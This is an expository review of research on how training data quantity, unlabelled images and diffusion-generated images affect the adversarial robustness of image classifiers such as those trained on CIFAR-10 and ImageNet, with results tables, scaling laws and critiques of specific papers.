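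An adversarially trained network given all of CIFAR-10's training data fitted the training images almost perfectly, even under attack. On test images it had 87% standard accuracy but only 47% robust accuracy, a boundary error of 40 points. A similar experiment on MNIST gave about 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test images. The 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the best published in 2018. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported a record 73.71%, using a larger network and 500 million training samples, most of them generated.

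### About five points for each doubling

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured certified robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 36/255. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points. Whenever they divided the training set by k, they multiplied the number of passes by k. This kept the number of updates the same, which separated the effect of data from the effect of computation.

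More images also raise standard accuracy. Some of those 5 points therefore come from images that the classifier trained on less data misclassified even without an attack, so the boundary error falls by less than 5 points per doubling.

Results on the other data sets suggest that the straight line is the middle of an S-shaped curve. On CIFAR-100, which divides the same number of images among 100 classes, certified accuracy started near chance and barely changed while data were scarce. On MNIST, it flattened as it approached 100%. If certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose steadily from 62% at 50,000 images by 5 points per doubling of the data, it would reach 90% at about 2.4 million images. The number needed is probably higher, because the curve flattens near the top.

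Prach and Lampert do not know why accuracy rises with the logarithm of the training-set size, but they offer two rough explanations. One assumes that the classifier's answer for a test image depends only on the k nearest training images. When the nth training image is added, it has probability k/n of being among the k nearest so far. Doubling the training set therefore changes the list of nearest images about 0.7k times on average, whether the set grows from 500 to 1,000 or from 25,000 to 50,000. If each change improves accuracy by the same amount, each doubling also improves it by about the same amount.

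The other explanation is that robust accuracy improves steadily as the nearest training image gets closer. If images vary in about 28 independent ways, as Prach and Lampert estimate for CIFAR-10, the distance to that image shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/28), or about 2.4% each time n doubles. Over the range of sizes in the experiment, the distance falls almost linearly with the logarithm of n, so robust accuracy would rise almost linearly too.

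More computation without more data had a much smaller effect. When Prach and Lampert kept the training set fixed and trained for longer, certified accuracy rose at first and then flattened. They expect the best results from increasing both, since the extra training can then use more examples.

### Directions that only an ordinary network can use

Robust networks can barely use the faint principal components of CIFAR-10, which hold about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network reached 85% test accuracy with them, but when Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network on them, its certified accuracy was 9% even on the training images, no better than guessing among ten classes. An ordinary network still classified 39% of test images correctly from the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, while a robust one could not certify even its training images.

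Images that differ only in these components are close together, so a 1-Lipschitz network has to give them similar scores, and a small change can reverse the ranking of the classes. More data cannot change this, and can help a robust network only by improving what it learns from the larger components.

This would explain why standard accuracy levels off first in the subsampling experiments, since ordinary training can use faint patterns that take few examples to learn. It also suggests that network design is not the main obstacle. Prach and Lampert built one 1-Lipschitz architecture and changed only a parameter of its loss function. At one setting it had 93.2% standard accuracy and 0.0% certified accuracy, and at another it had 76.8% standard accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy.

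### Robust overfitting

Under ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or stays level even after a network has fitted every training image. Adversarial training behaves differently. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy throughout training. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. It then fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images kept going down. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried:

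| Data set | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to choose the stopping point, so that they didn't have to use the test images. With a smaller CIFAR-10 network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 53.3% peak on the test images. Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. Zhang and colleagues' TRADES method had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, while plain adversarial training with the same network reached 57.7% at its best point.

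Schmidt and colleagues reported 47% for CIFAR-10, close to the 48.6% at the end of this training run. So some of the shortfall they attributed to a lack of data, perhaps 8 or 9 points, probably came from training for too long.

There is good reason to think robust overfitting is itself a symptom of too little data. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights and two methods of altering the training images, and none clearly improved on early stopping. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy, but long training reduced it just as clearly. Only adding 500,000 images with machine-made labels helped, raising robust accuracy to 59.8% when combined with early stopping. With these images, the learning curves showed no severe overfitting, though robust accuracy varied a lot from one training pass to the next.

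Overfitting is worse at larger budgets, as this explanation predicts. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared CIFAR-10 budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and found severe overfitting at the larger ones but only a slight effect at 2/255. Larger budgets also require more examples in the Gaussian model. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) found a related threshold in experiments on synthetic data with 2 to 22 training examples. Networks that had fitted their training set under attack were still robust on new inputs if the number of examples times the square of the signal-to-noise ratio was large enough.

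ImageNet fits this account less neatly. It has about 1.3 million training images, far more than the other sets, yet it had the largest drop. It also has 1,000 classes and much larger images, so it may still have too little data for its difficulty, but the number of images alone clearly does not predict how severe the overfitting will be. Other researchers attribute robust overfitting to wrong labels or to the network memorizing examples it cannot classify robustly in any general way. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and averaging the network's weights over time only partly relieve.

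### Adversarial training with very few examples

When training examples are scarce, adversarial training can leave a classifier less robust than ordinary training would. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) found this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for attacks that remove information about the class, such as covering part of an object, rather than faint changes spread over the whole image.

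The proof is for a linear classifier. One feature of each input indicates the class and equals +r/2 or −r/2. The other d − 1 features are noise, here with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can change only the informative feature, and by less than r/2, so its sign always matches the true class. If the number of training examples, n, is less than d − 1, a classifier can separate them using the noise alone, with a margin γ of roughly √((d − 1)/n).

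Training selects the classifier with the widest margin on the training examples, which weights the informative feature and the noise in the ratio r/2 to γ. Adversarial training with budget ε_train first moves every example towards the boundary along the informative feature. That feature now adds less to the margin, so the ratio drops to (r/2 − ε_train) to γ and the classifier relies more on noise. Its robust error at a test budget of ε is

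$$R_{\text{rob}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})\,(r/2-\varepsilon)}{\gamma}\right)$$

This increases with ε_train. For example, with 10,000 features, 50 examples, r = 12 and a budget of 4.5, γ is about 14.1 and the errors are:

| Training | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 25.7% | 26.2% |
| Adversarial | 26.2% | 17.5% | 43.7% |

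Adversarial training makes adversarial examples less common here, reducing boundary error by 8 points, but it increases error on unperturbed inputs by nearly 26 points.

Clarysse and colleagues saw the same pattern in photographs. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, adversarial training against a 2 × 2 black square placed anywhere in the image gave a higher robust error than ordinary training, and on large subsets it gave a lower one. They also pasted pictures of land birds and water birds onto various backgrounds and let the attacker brighten or darken the bird. Adversarial training hurt below about 200 training images and helped above that. Against motion blur, it hurt slightly with 20 images and helped with 50. Early stopping did not remove the effect. For the black squares, searching more exactly for the worst position during training increased the harm, because the square then covered the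 useful part of the image more reliably.

These conditions can arise in practice, since stickers, blur and bad lighting are realistic threats, and someone adapting a pretrained network to a specialized task, as in the bird experiments, may have only a few dozen labelled images. However, the crossover points are low, and Clarysse and colleagues still regard adversarial training as one of the most effective defences against small ℓ∞ changes.

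### The staircase problem

More often, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, for example from 95.2% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, point out that the standard and adversarially trained networks both classify all their training images correctly, so accuracy drops only on new images. But adversarial training also reduces the boundary error from 91.7 to 41.5 points.

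They built a simple problem to show how a shortage of data can cause this loss even when one rule is best for both purposes. The task is to predict the input rounded to the nearest whole number. Nearly all inputs are already whole numbers, and the rest lie slightly above or below a whole number. The attacker can move an input between a whole number and the points just beside it.

The graph of the correct rule looks like a staircase, but a straight line passes through all of its whole-number points. With 40 examples, ordinary training finds roughly that line and is right on almost all inputs. Adversarial training has to make the prediction flat around each training example, so it learns steps where there are examples and predicts poorly elsewhere. With 25,000 examples, every whole number appears in the training set, and adversarial training has the lower error because it also predicts the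 rare in-between inputs correctly.

The harm depends on the robust rule being more complicated than the simplest rule that fits unaltered data. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the correct output the same for every input, so that the robust rule was a flat line, adversarial training had lower error than standard training at every sample size. Real data sets differ in the same way. On MNIST, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, especially when there were few training images. On CIFAR-10, it reduced standard accuracy, but the reduction shrank as the training set grew.

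Raghunathan and colleagues inferred that enough data would close the gap on CIFAR-10, and later results point in that direction. The 2024 network with 73.71% robust accuracy has 93.68% standard accuracy, only 1.5 points below the ordinary network, though it is also much larger.

### When more data lowers accuracy

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that adding data can make an adversarially trained classifier worse. They measured its loss on unaltered inputs, so their results concern standard performance and not the prevalence of adversarial examples. Their main theorem covers two Gaussian classes whose centres lie at +μ and −μ in each feature, and it describes three regimes:

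- If the budget is small compared with μ, more data always helps.
- If the budget is just below μ, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again as data are added.
- If the budget is at least μ, the loss eventually rises with every added example.

The proof of the middle regime appears to contain an error. For a single feature, let u be the average of the training inputs after each is multiplied by its label. The average adversarial loss for a weight w is then ε|w| − uw, which is lowest at w = 0 when |u| < ε. The proof instead uses a formula that selects the most negative weight allowed when 0 < u < ε. With u = 0.5, ε = 0.9 and weights between −1 and 1, that formula selects w = −1, which has a loss of 1.4, while w = 0 has a loss of 0. With the correct weight, the loss on unaltered inputs falls steadily with more data at every budget below μ.

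The rise at budgets above μ remains after the correction. It happens because more data make it clearer that the attacker can overwhelm the feature, so adversarial training discards it, although it would still be useful on unaltered inputs. With μ = 1, a noise level of 2 and a budget of 1.1, u exceeds the budget by luck 48% of the time when there is one example, and the classifier then uses the feature in the right direction. This happens 31% of the time with 100 examples and only 2% with 1,600, because u settles close to 1.

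The formula comes from Chen, Min and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proves that more data can widen the difference in standard performance between adversarial and ordinary training before narrowing it. This still happens with the corrected weight. For μ = 1, a noise level of 2 and a budget of 0.5, the difference in loss is about ten times as large with 16 examples as with one, and almost zero by 100 examples.

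Min and colleagues also ran simulations that do not depend on the formula. They trained a one-feature classifier to minimize the number of errors under attack, and at budgets between 0.7 and 1.0 times μ, its error on unaltered inputs rose for a while as training data was added. For a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide margin, the error rose throughout at a budget of 0.7. The simulations used only one or two features and heavily overlapping classes.

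In another of their constructions, every added example increases the error once the perturbation budget exceeds the distance between the two classes, because training then applies each example's label to a region that contains a point of the other class. An attacker with a budget that large can change an input's true class, so the altered inputs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, people still recognize the object, and robust accuracy rose with more images in every subsampling experiment described above.

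A poorly chosen training budget may account for much of the harm in the simpler models. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) analysed linear classifiers with optimal values for the training budget and the penalty on large weights, and all three of its measures of robust error fell as the training set grew. On real images, the kind of example added can matter more than the number. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks became less robust when their training subsets included the hardest images.

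## Adding unlabelled and generated data

Developers can download millions of photographs automatically, but a person usually has to look at each one to label it, so few developers could afford to label all the extra examples that a robust classifier needs. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, independently found that nearly all of the extra examples can be unlabelled.

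Unlabelled data can help make a classifier robust because an attack adds errors only where it changes the classifier's answer, and Uesato and colleagues point out that measuring such changes requires no labels. It only requires comparing the classifier's answer on an image with its answers on slightly altered copies. These changes also cause most of the errors under attack. For the defended CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, they add about 41 percentage points to an error rate of 13% on unaltered images.

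Both groups used self-training, an old method for learning from unlabelled data, with a robust last step:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Use its answers as labels for the unlabelled inputs. These are known as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets with a robust method.

The ordinary classifier only has to be accurate on unaltered inputs, which takes far fewer labels than robustness does. For the last step, Carmon and colleagues used the loss function of TRADES, the training method from Zhang's group:

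$$L_{\text{robust}}(x,y) = -\log p(y\,|\,x) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,x')\big)$$

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to class y for input x. Only the first term uses the label. The KL divergence measures how far the attacker can shift these probabilities, and λ sets its weight.

### One label and 53 unlabelled inputs

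In the Gaussian model, self-training repeats the averaging step with pseudo-labels ỹ in place of true ones. If a share p of the m pseudo-labels is wrong, then

$$w = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\tilde y_i x_i \;\approx\; (1-2p)\,\theta + \text{noise}$$

because each correct pseudo-label contributes θ and each wrong one −θ. The noise in each weight has a standard deviation of about σ/√m. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by the same positive number changes none of its answers, so wrong pseudo-labels weaken the signal without turning it in a wrong direction. More unlabelled inputs then average out the noise. (The first classifier's own errors do tilt the result slightly. The tilt has a length of at most 0.8σ, or 12 in the million-feature example, where θ has a length of 1,000.)

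In that example, one labelled input was enough for a standard error of 5 in a million, so nearly all the pseudo-labels are right. At a budget of 0.5, 53 unlabelled inputs leave under 1% of inputs open to attack, just as 53 labelled ones did. If a third of the pseudo-labels were wrong, the signal would shrink to a third of its size and the learner would need nine times as many inputs, about 480.

Uesato and colleagues proved that one label and a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to ε²√d are enough for a robust error of 1%. This number is of the same order as when all the inputs are labelled. Carmon and colleagues studied a noisier version of the problem, where it takes n₀ labels just to reach a standard error of 1/3. The number of unlabelled inputs they showed to be sufficient is 72 times the number of labelled ones, but both numbers grow at the same rate.

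Unrelated inputs also slow learning in this model, though less than the same share of wrong labels does. Suppose only a share r of the unlabelled inputs belongs to either class and the rest are pure noise. The signal shrinks to r times its size while the noise stays the same, so the learner needs 1/r² times as many inputs in total. If half the inputs are unrelated, it needs four times as many, whereas if half the pseudo-labels were wrong, no signal would remain.

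On Prach and Lampert's hypercube, an ordinary classifier uses the faint feature in unaltered inputs, so it would pseudo-label every corner correctly. Self-training would therefore remove the need for almost all human labels, but a robust learner would still need some 16 million inputs to learn the table.

### Gains on photographs

Both groups tested self-training on real images, in most cases by hiding labels that they had, which let them compare pseudo-labels with true ones:

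| Experiment | Labelled images | Extra images | Robust accuracy, labelled images only | With extra images, unlabelled | With extra images, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 (Uesato and colleagues) | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, budget 0.01 (Uesato and colleagues) | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| SVHN, budget 4/255 (Carmon and colleagues) | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
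| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 (Carmon and colleagues) | 50,000 | 500,000 | 55.4% | 62.5% | – |

In the first three rows, the unlabelled images gave 94%, 91% and 96% of the improvement that the same images gave with true labels. For the last row, Carmon and colleagues took new images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They also found that training on 8,000 labelled images and the 500,000 unlabelled ones worked better than training on 50,000 labelled images alone.

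Part of the gain in robust accuracy comes from classifying more unperturbed images correctly. In the last row, standard accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%, so the boundary error fell only from 29.5 to 27.2 points. On SVHN, with 531,000 extra images, the boundary error fell much further, from 19.4 to 11.1 points.

The final robust training step is essential. When Carmon and colleagues used the same 500,000 images for ordinary self-training, the network reached 96.4% standard accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. Adding new images also helped more than altering the labelled ones, since two strong augmentation methods, Cutout and AutoAugment, gave essentially no improvement.

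The measured gain depends on the attack. With 200,000 web images, the network trained by Uesato and colleagues beat TRADES by 5.07 points under a 20-step gradient attack but by only 0.77 under a stronger one. Their best result under the stronger attack, 56.30% against 52.58% for TRADES, came from a network three times as deep, so that gain cannot be credited entirely to the images. Carmon and colleagues provide better evidence that the gain is real. They also measured certified accuracy, which no choice of attack can inflate, and it rose from 58.6% to 63.8% at a budget of 2/255. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports AutoAttack accuracy for the same type of network of 57.55% with Carmon's 500,000 images and 54.56% without them. For a well-tuned method, three points is probably a fairer estimate of the gain than seven.

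### Which unlabelled images help

Self-training on photographs also tolerates many wrong pseudo-labels. Uesato and colleagues replaced pseudo-labels with random wrong classes and saw little change in robust accuracy up to an error rate of about 20%. Even with half of the pseudo-labels wrong, robust accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

The choice of unlabelled images mattered more. With 4,000 labels and 32,000 unlabelled images, robust accuracy was 5.5 points lower when the unlabelled images came from the web collection rather than CIFAR-10. With all of CIFAR-10's labels, adding 200,000 web images gave 53.35% accuracy under the stronger attack, but adding 500,000 gave 48.99%, worse than adding none. Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger set's higher share of unrelated images.

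Carmon and colleagues drew 500,000 images from the same collection and found that they improved robustness. The difference may lie in how the two groups chose their images. Uesato's group took pictures from relevant web searches and ranked them by the confidence of a classifier that knew only the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Such a classifier has to assign a picture of a teapot to one of those ten classes, and may do so with high confidence. Carmon's group trained their classifier with an eleventh class for everything else. Nobody compared the two selection methods directly, so this explanation remains a guess. Even Carmon's group saw diminishing returns, with 100,000 images giving about half the gain of 500,000.

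### Images from a generator

A generator can produce any number of images that resemble CIFAR-10, while a web collection contains a limited number. The usual choice of generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. It creates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

Gowal and colleagues showed in 2021 that adversarial training benefits from large sets of generated images, and Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a better generator increases the benefit. These sets grew to as many as 50 million images, and Wang's group reached 70.69% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* describes a network that reached 73.71% in 2024. It was trained on 300 million different generated images, some of them used twice, with one real image for every seven generated ones.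 Real images were not essential at that point, since a network trained on generated images alone reached 71.7%.

To test how far this could go, the same researchers trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million images, using each image about once. The images came from seven generators, which were three kinds of diffusion model run for different numbers of steps. The researchers measured each generator's quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images inside an image-recognition network. The FIDs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54, where zero would mean that the statistics match.

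To these runs they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the test loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows, while E′ is the loss that remains however large both become. Image quality enters through the two primed terms, which simplify to

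$$B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{q} \qquad\qquad E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{p}$$

where p and q are fitted constants. Worse images therefore raise the final floor as well as the number of images needed to approach it. The researchers fitted the main constants on 40 runs with the best generator, and p and q on three others. The formula then predicted the losses for two generators that it had not been fitted to, although it did poorly on the worst one. For that generator they needed a formula in which low quality limits what more images can add.

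The law also gives the best way to spend a fixed amount of computation. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a larger network means fewer images. The loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}$$

With good images, the fitted exponents imply that the network and training set should grow at nearly the same rate. With the worst images, a simpler fit implies that most extra computation should go into the network, since more bad images add little. By this standard, Wang's group used too large a network and too few images. With the same computation, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, while their network of 267 million reached 70.69%.

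Improving the generated images may reduce the loss more than any increase in computation and data. With the present images, which have an FID of 1.76, the law predicts a loss of 0.61 for 10²⁵ operations and 0.56 for unlimited computation and data. With an FID of zero, it predicts 0.53 for 10²⁵ operations.

### What a generator can add

A classifier can learn something new from 300 million generated CIFAR-10 images, even though the generator's only information about photographs comes from the 50,000 training images and the assumptions in its design.

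In the Gaussian model, whether generated data improves robustness depends on the assumptions. A generator might average n labelled examples to estimate the class centres, then produce new inputs around its estimate. A classifier that averages a huge number of these inputs recovers the generator's estimate, including its errors, so it is no more robust than if it had averaged the n real examples.

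Now suppose that the generator's design forces all million entries of θ to be equal, as they are in the example. It can then pool the million features of a single real input and estimate their common value, 1, to within about 0.015. A hundred inputs from this generator are enough to make the averaging classifier resist practically every attack at a budget of 0.5, whereas the one real input left almost everything open to attack. The generated inputs carry the assumption over to a classifier that did not have it. (If the assumption were false, they would carry the mistake over too.)

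Something similar probably happens with photographs. Diffusion models seem to learn regularities from 50,000 images that adversarial training on the same images misses, and the classifier then learns them from the generated images. A steady supply of new images also keeps the classifier from memorizing individual ones, which is a likely cause of robust overfitting. The experiments do not separate the two effects.

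Some generated sets also bring in outside information. Prach and Lampert report that the best 1-Lipschitz network at the time had 78.1% certified accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 36/255, compared with about 62% for their own networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Its developers had added a million generated images, which they had filtered with a model trained on 940 million images. When Prach and Lampert trained networks of the same size on up to a million generated images, the gains continued past 50,000 images but eventually shrank.

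A generator that only reproduced its training set would have an FID close to zero against that set but would add no new images. The law's prediction for an FID of zero therefore makes sense only for an unlimited supply of images that are both realistic and new, and it is unclear how a generator could learn to make those from 50,000 examples.

### The plateau at 90%

Even with such a supply, the scaling law predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The network that reached 73.71% took a little over 10²¹ operations. These figures extrapolate across nine orders of magnitude and assume current training methods, so they are more useful as evidence that scale alone is a poor route to robustness than as a forecast.

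To check whether the plateau was real, the researchers took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The researchers assumed that people would get the other 7,371 right, which put average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports that 727 attacked images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid, meaning that they no longer fit their labels. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four human classifiers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. In places the paper puts the invalid share at about 10%, but that figure is the average human error, a less strict measure that includes mistakes unrelated to the attack. The same people also misread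 more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these tiny pictures, which accounts for roughly 3 or 4 of the 10 points. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the altered image showed a recognizable object of another class.

An image whose true class has changed is not an adversarial example, so the usual benchmark overstates how common adversarial examples are for the most robust networks. Without the 727 invalid images, the best network's robust accuracy is 79.49%. Its boundary error is 20.0 points on the full test set and could be as low as 13.7 on the remaining images, if the network classified all 727 correctly before the attack. The true figure is probably higher, because AutoAttack may have changed some images more than it needed to, and a smaller change could have fooled the network while leaving the object recognizable. The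 count of invalid images is also rough because it relies on only three people, all from the research team.

Progress on the benchmark seems to have slowed since. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in robustness guarantees, still gives 74% as the best empirical result on CIFAR-10. Generated images have also raised the certified accuracy of such networks by up to 8 points, but Brau and colleagues doubt that these gains can continue indefinitely.

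### Choosing which examples to attack

If computation limits how many images a developer can use, one remedy is to attack only some of them during training. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attacked a quarter of each batch and trained on the rest unaltered. Their best method favours images for which the score of the true class is close to that of its nearest rival, since these probably lie near the decision boundary. Another favours images whose gradients point the same way as the batch's average gradient. On CIFAR-10 they measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD:

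| Images attacked in training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| A random quarter | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| A quarter, chosen by gradient | 73.48% | 32.19% |
| A quarter, chosen by closeness of scores | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |

The 10-point advantage over a random quarter suggests that the choice of quarter matters. It is much less certain that attacking a quarter works as well as attacking everything. Rice's group reached 53.1% with adversarial training on a small CIFAR-10 network, so 38.02% is a weak baseline. The ordinary network's 11.55% is also suspicious, because a strong attack at this budget normally reduces such networks' accuracy to zero, and the results include no AutoAttack figures. Reported training time fell by only 22%, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, although Ye and colleagues describe the saving as nearly twofold.

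Savings of this kind would matter most on larger data sets, where adversarial training takes far more computation. Luo and colleagues trained on ImageNet, using only two attack steps per image to limit computation. Their method is meant to stop the classifier from relying on misleading backgrounds, and they compared it with others on matched networks rather than aiming for a record. It reached 67.12% standard accuracy and 42.85% AutoAttack accuracy at a budget of 4/255, which leaves a boundary error of 24.3 points at half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Robust accuracy was only 8.72 points higher on the training images than on the test images, so the network also failed under attack on many of the images it had trained on. More images would probably help little unless the network grew as well.

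## Does more data help without adversarial training?

Most classifiers in use are trained without adversarial training, because it takes several times as much computation and usually lowers standard accuracy somewhat. A larger training set makes these classifiers somewhat better at recognizing visibly altered images, but it seems to help little or not at all against an attacker who searches for the most harmful small change.

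### Thirty-six image classifiers

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 published image classifiers whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The classifiers had to recognize ImageNet's classes in six kinds of altered image:

- photographs with a random change of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
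- photographs under a semi-transparent pattern of circles
- photographs under a semi-transparent pattern of polygons
- objects cut out and pasted onto a black or noisy background
- photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion
- paintings, sketches and embroideries of the same kinds of object

These are black-box alterations with no size limit, and most are easy to see. To check that the true class remained recognizable, the researchers showed six participants photographs altered with one of the most effective polygon patterns. The participants still averaged more than 93% accuracy in choosing among ten classes.

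For each classifier the researchers averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over the six groups. They then fitted a line to the results, where D is the number of training images:

$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} D$$

Each tenfold increase in data therefore goes with a fall of 3.16 percentage points. The largest training set is about 18,000 times the size of the smallest, and over that range the formula gives a fall from 36% to 23%.

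The benefit varied with the type of alteration and was largest for paintings and sketches. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest this is because large collections already contain such pictures but few images with artificial noise or blur.

### Separating data from model size

Developers usually train larger models on larger data sets. Among these 36 classifiers the correlation between the two sizes was 0.59, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A line fitted to data size alone therefore gives data some of the credit that belongs to the models. A second fit, with N as the number of parameters, separates the two:

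$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} N$$

At a fixed model size, ten times as much data lowers the success rate by only 0.46 points, while a model ten times as large lowers it by 12.53. This is consistent with the 3.16-point drop in the first fit, because training sets ten times as large came with models about 1.6 times as large on average in this collection. By the second formula, that difference in model size lowers the success rate by 2.7 points, and adding the 0.46 points from data gives 3.16.

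Over the full range of the study, data accounts for about 2 points in the second formula, and model size accounts for about 27 as it grows from 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters.

The figure of 0.46 is probably too low, though, because the 36 models also differ in architecture, training method and image resolution, and a fit with two variables cannot account for all of these differences. Two closer comparisons in the same study show larger effects. One network, BEiTv2, had an average success rate of 25.4% after fine-tuning on ImageNet's usual 1.2 million images, and 20.1% when its developers first fine-tuned it on a 14-million-image version. Two MetaCLIP models with the same architecture, trained on 400 million and 2.5 billion images, had rates of 27.1% and 24.3%. The differences are about 5 and 3.5 points for each tenfold increase in data. Two pairs are not much evidence, but they suggest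 that the effect of data at a fixed model size is a few points, closer to the first formula than to the second.

Even a small gain from more data can be worthwhile because a larger training set, unlike a larger model, does not increase the compute needed to run the classifier.

### Curated and web-scale data

The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest success rate in the study, 10.3%. DINOv2 models learn from unlabeled images, in this case 142 million that their developers had selected carefully. Two of the SigLIP models came close, but they had trained on about 155 times as many images, taken from the web.

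Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that the quality of data can matter more than its volume. They fitted separate lines to models trained on web-crawled data and models trained on other data. The slopes were almost equal, but at the same data size, attack success rates were nearly 7 percentage points higher against the web-trained models. At that slope, a developer would need about 30 times as many web images to make up the difference.

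Curation may not fully explain DINOv2's result. For a model with DINOv2's parameters and data, the two-variable formula predicts an attack success rate of about 20%, and the rate for the largest DINOv2 network was 10 points lower. Swin V2, a supervised model trained on 14 million labelled images, beat its prediction by more, with a predicted rate of 30% and an actual rate of 16.8%. Its architecture or higher image resolution could explain this just as well as its data.

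A comparison of CLIP models holds more factors constant. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and it classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a fox". The study includes four large CLIP models with the same number of parameters:

| Training data | Images | Average ASR | ASR, hue change | ASR, faint circles | ASR, heavy circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
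| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 400 million | 27.1% | 16.1% | 23.2% | 83.0% |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 2.5 billion | 24.3% | 14.5% | 18.8% | 77.3% |
| DFN, filtered for quality | 2 billion | 24.0% | 10.8% | 15.0% | 87.7% |
| EVA-02, two collections combined | 2 billion | 18.5% | 11.5% | 11.6% | 69.8% |

Average rates for the three sets of 2 to 2.5 billion images differed by almost 6 points, more than the gain from using six times as much MetaCLIP data. EVA-02 also uses a modified network design, so part of its lead may not come from its data. The DFN model resisted colour changes and faint circles well but did worst of the four under heavy circles. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the quality filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects, which would leave the model with little practice at recognizing them.

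### The same kinds of model under white-box attack

The 36-model study used no gradient-based attacks and leaves open whether its trends would hold under them. Results under such attacks could be very different. In the Gaussian example with a million features, a deliberate attack moved the classifier's score about 800 times as far as random changes of the same size. A classifier can therefore get much better at handling changes not designed to fool it while its decision boundary stays just as close to its inputs.

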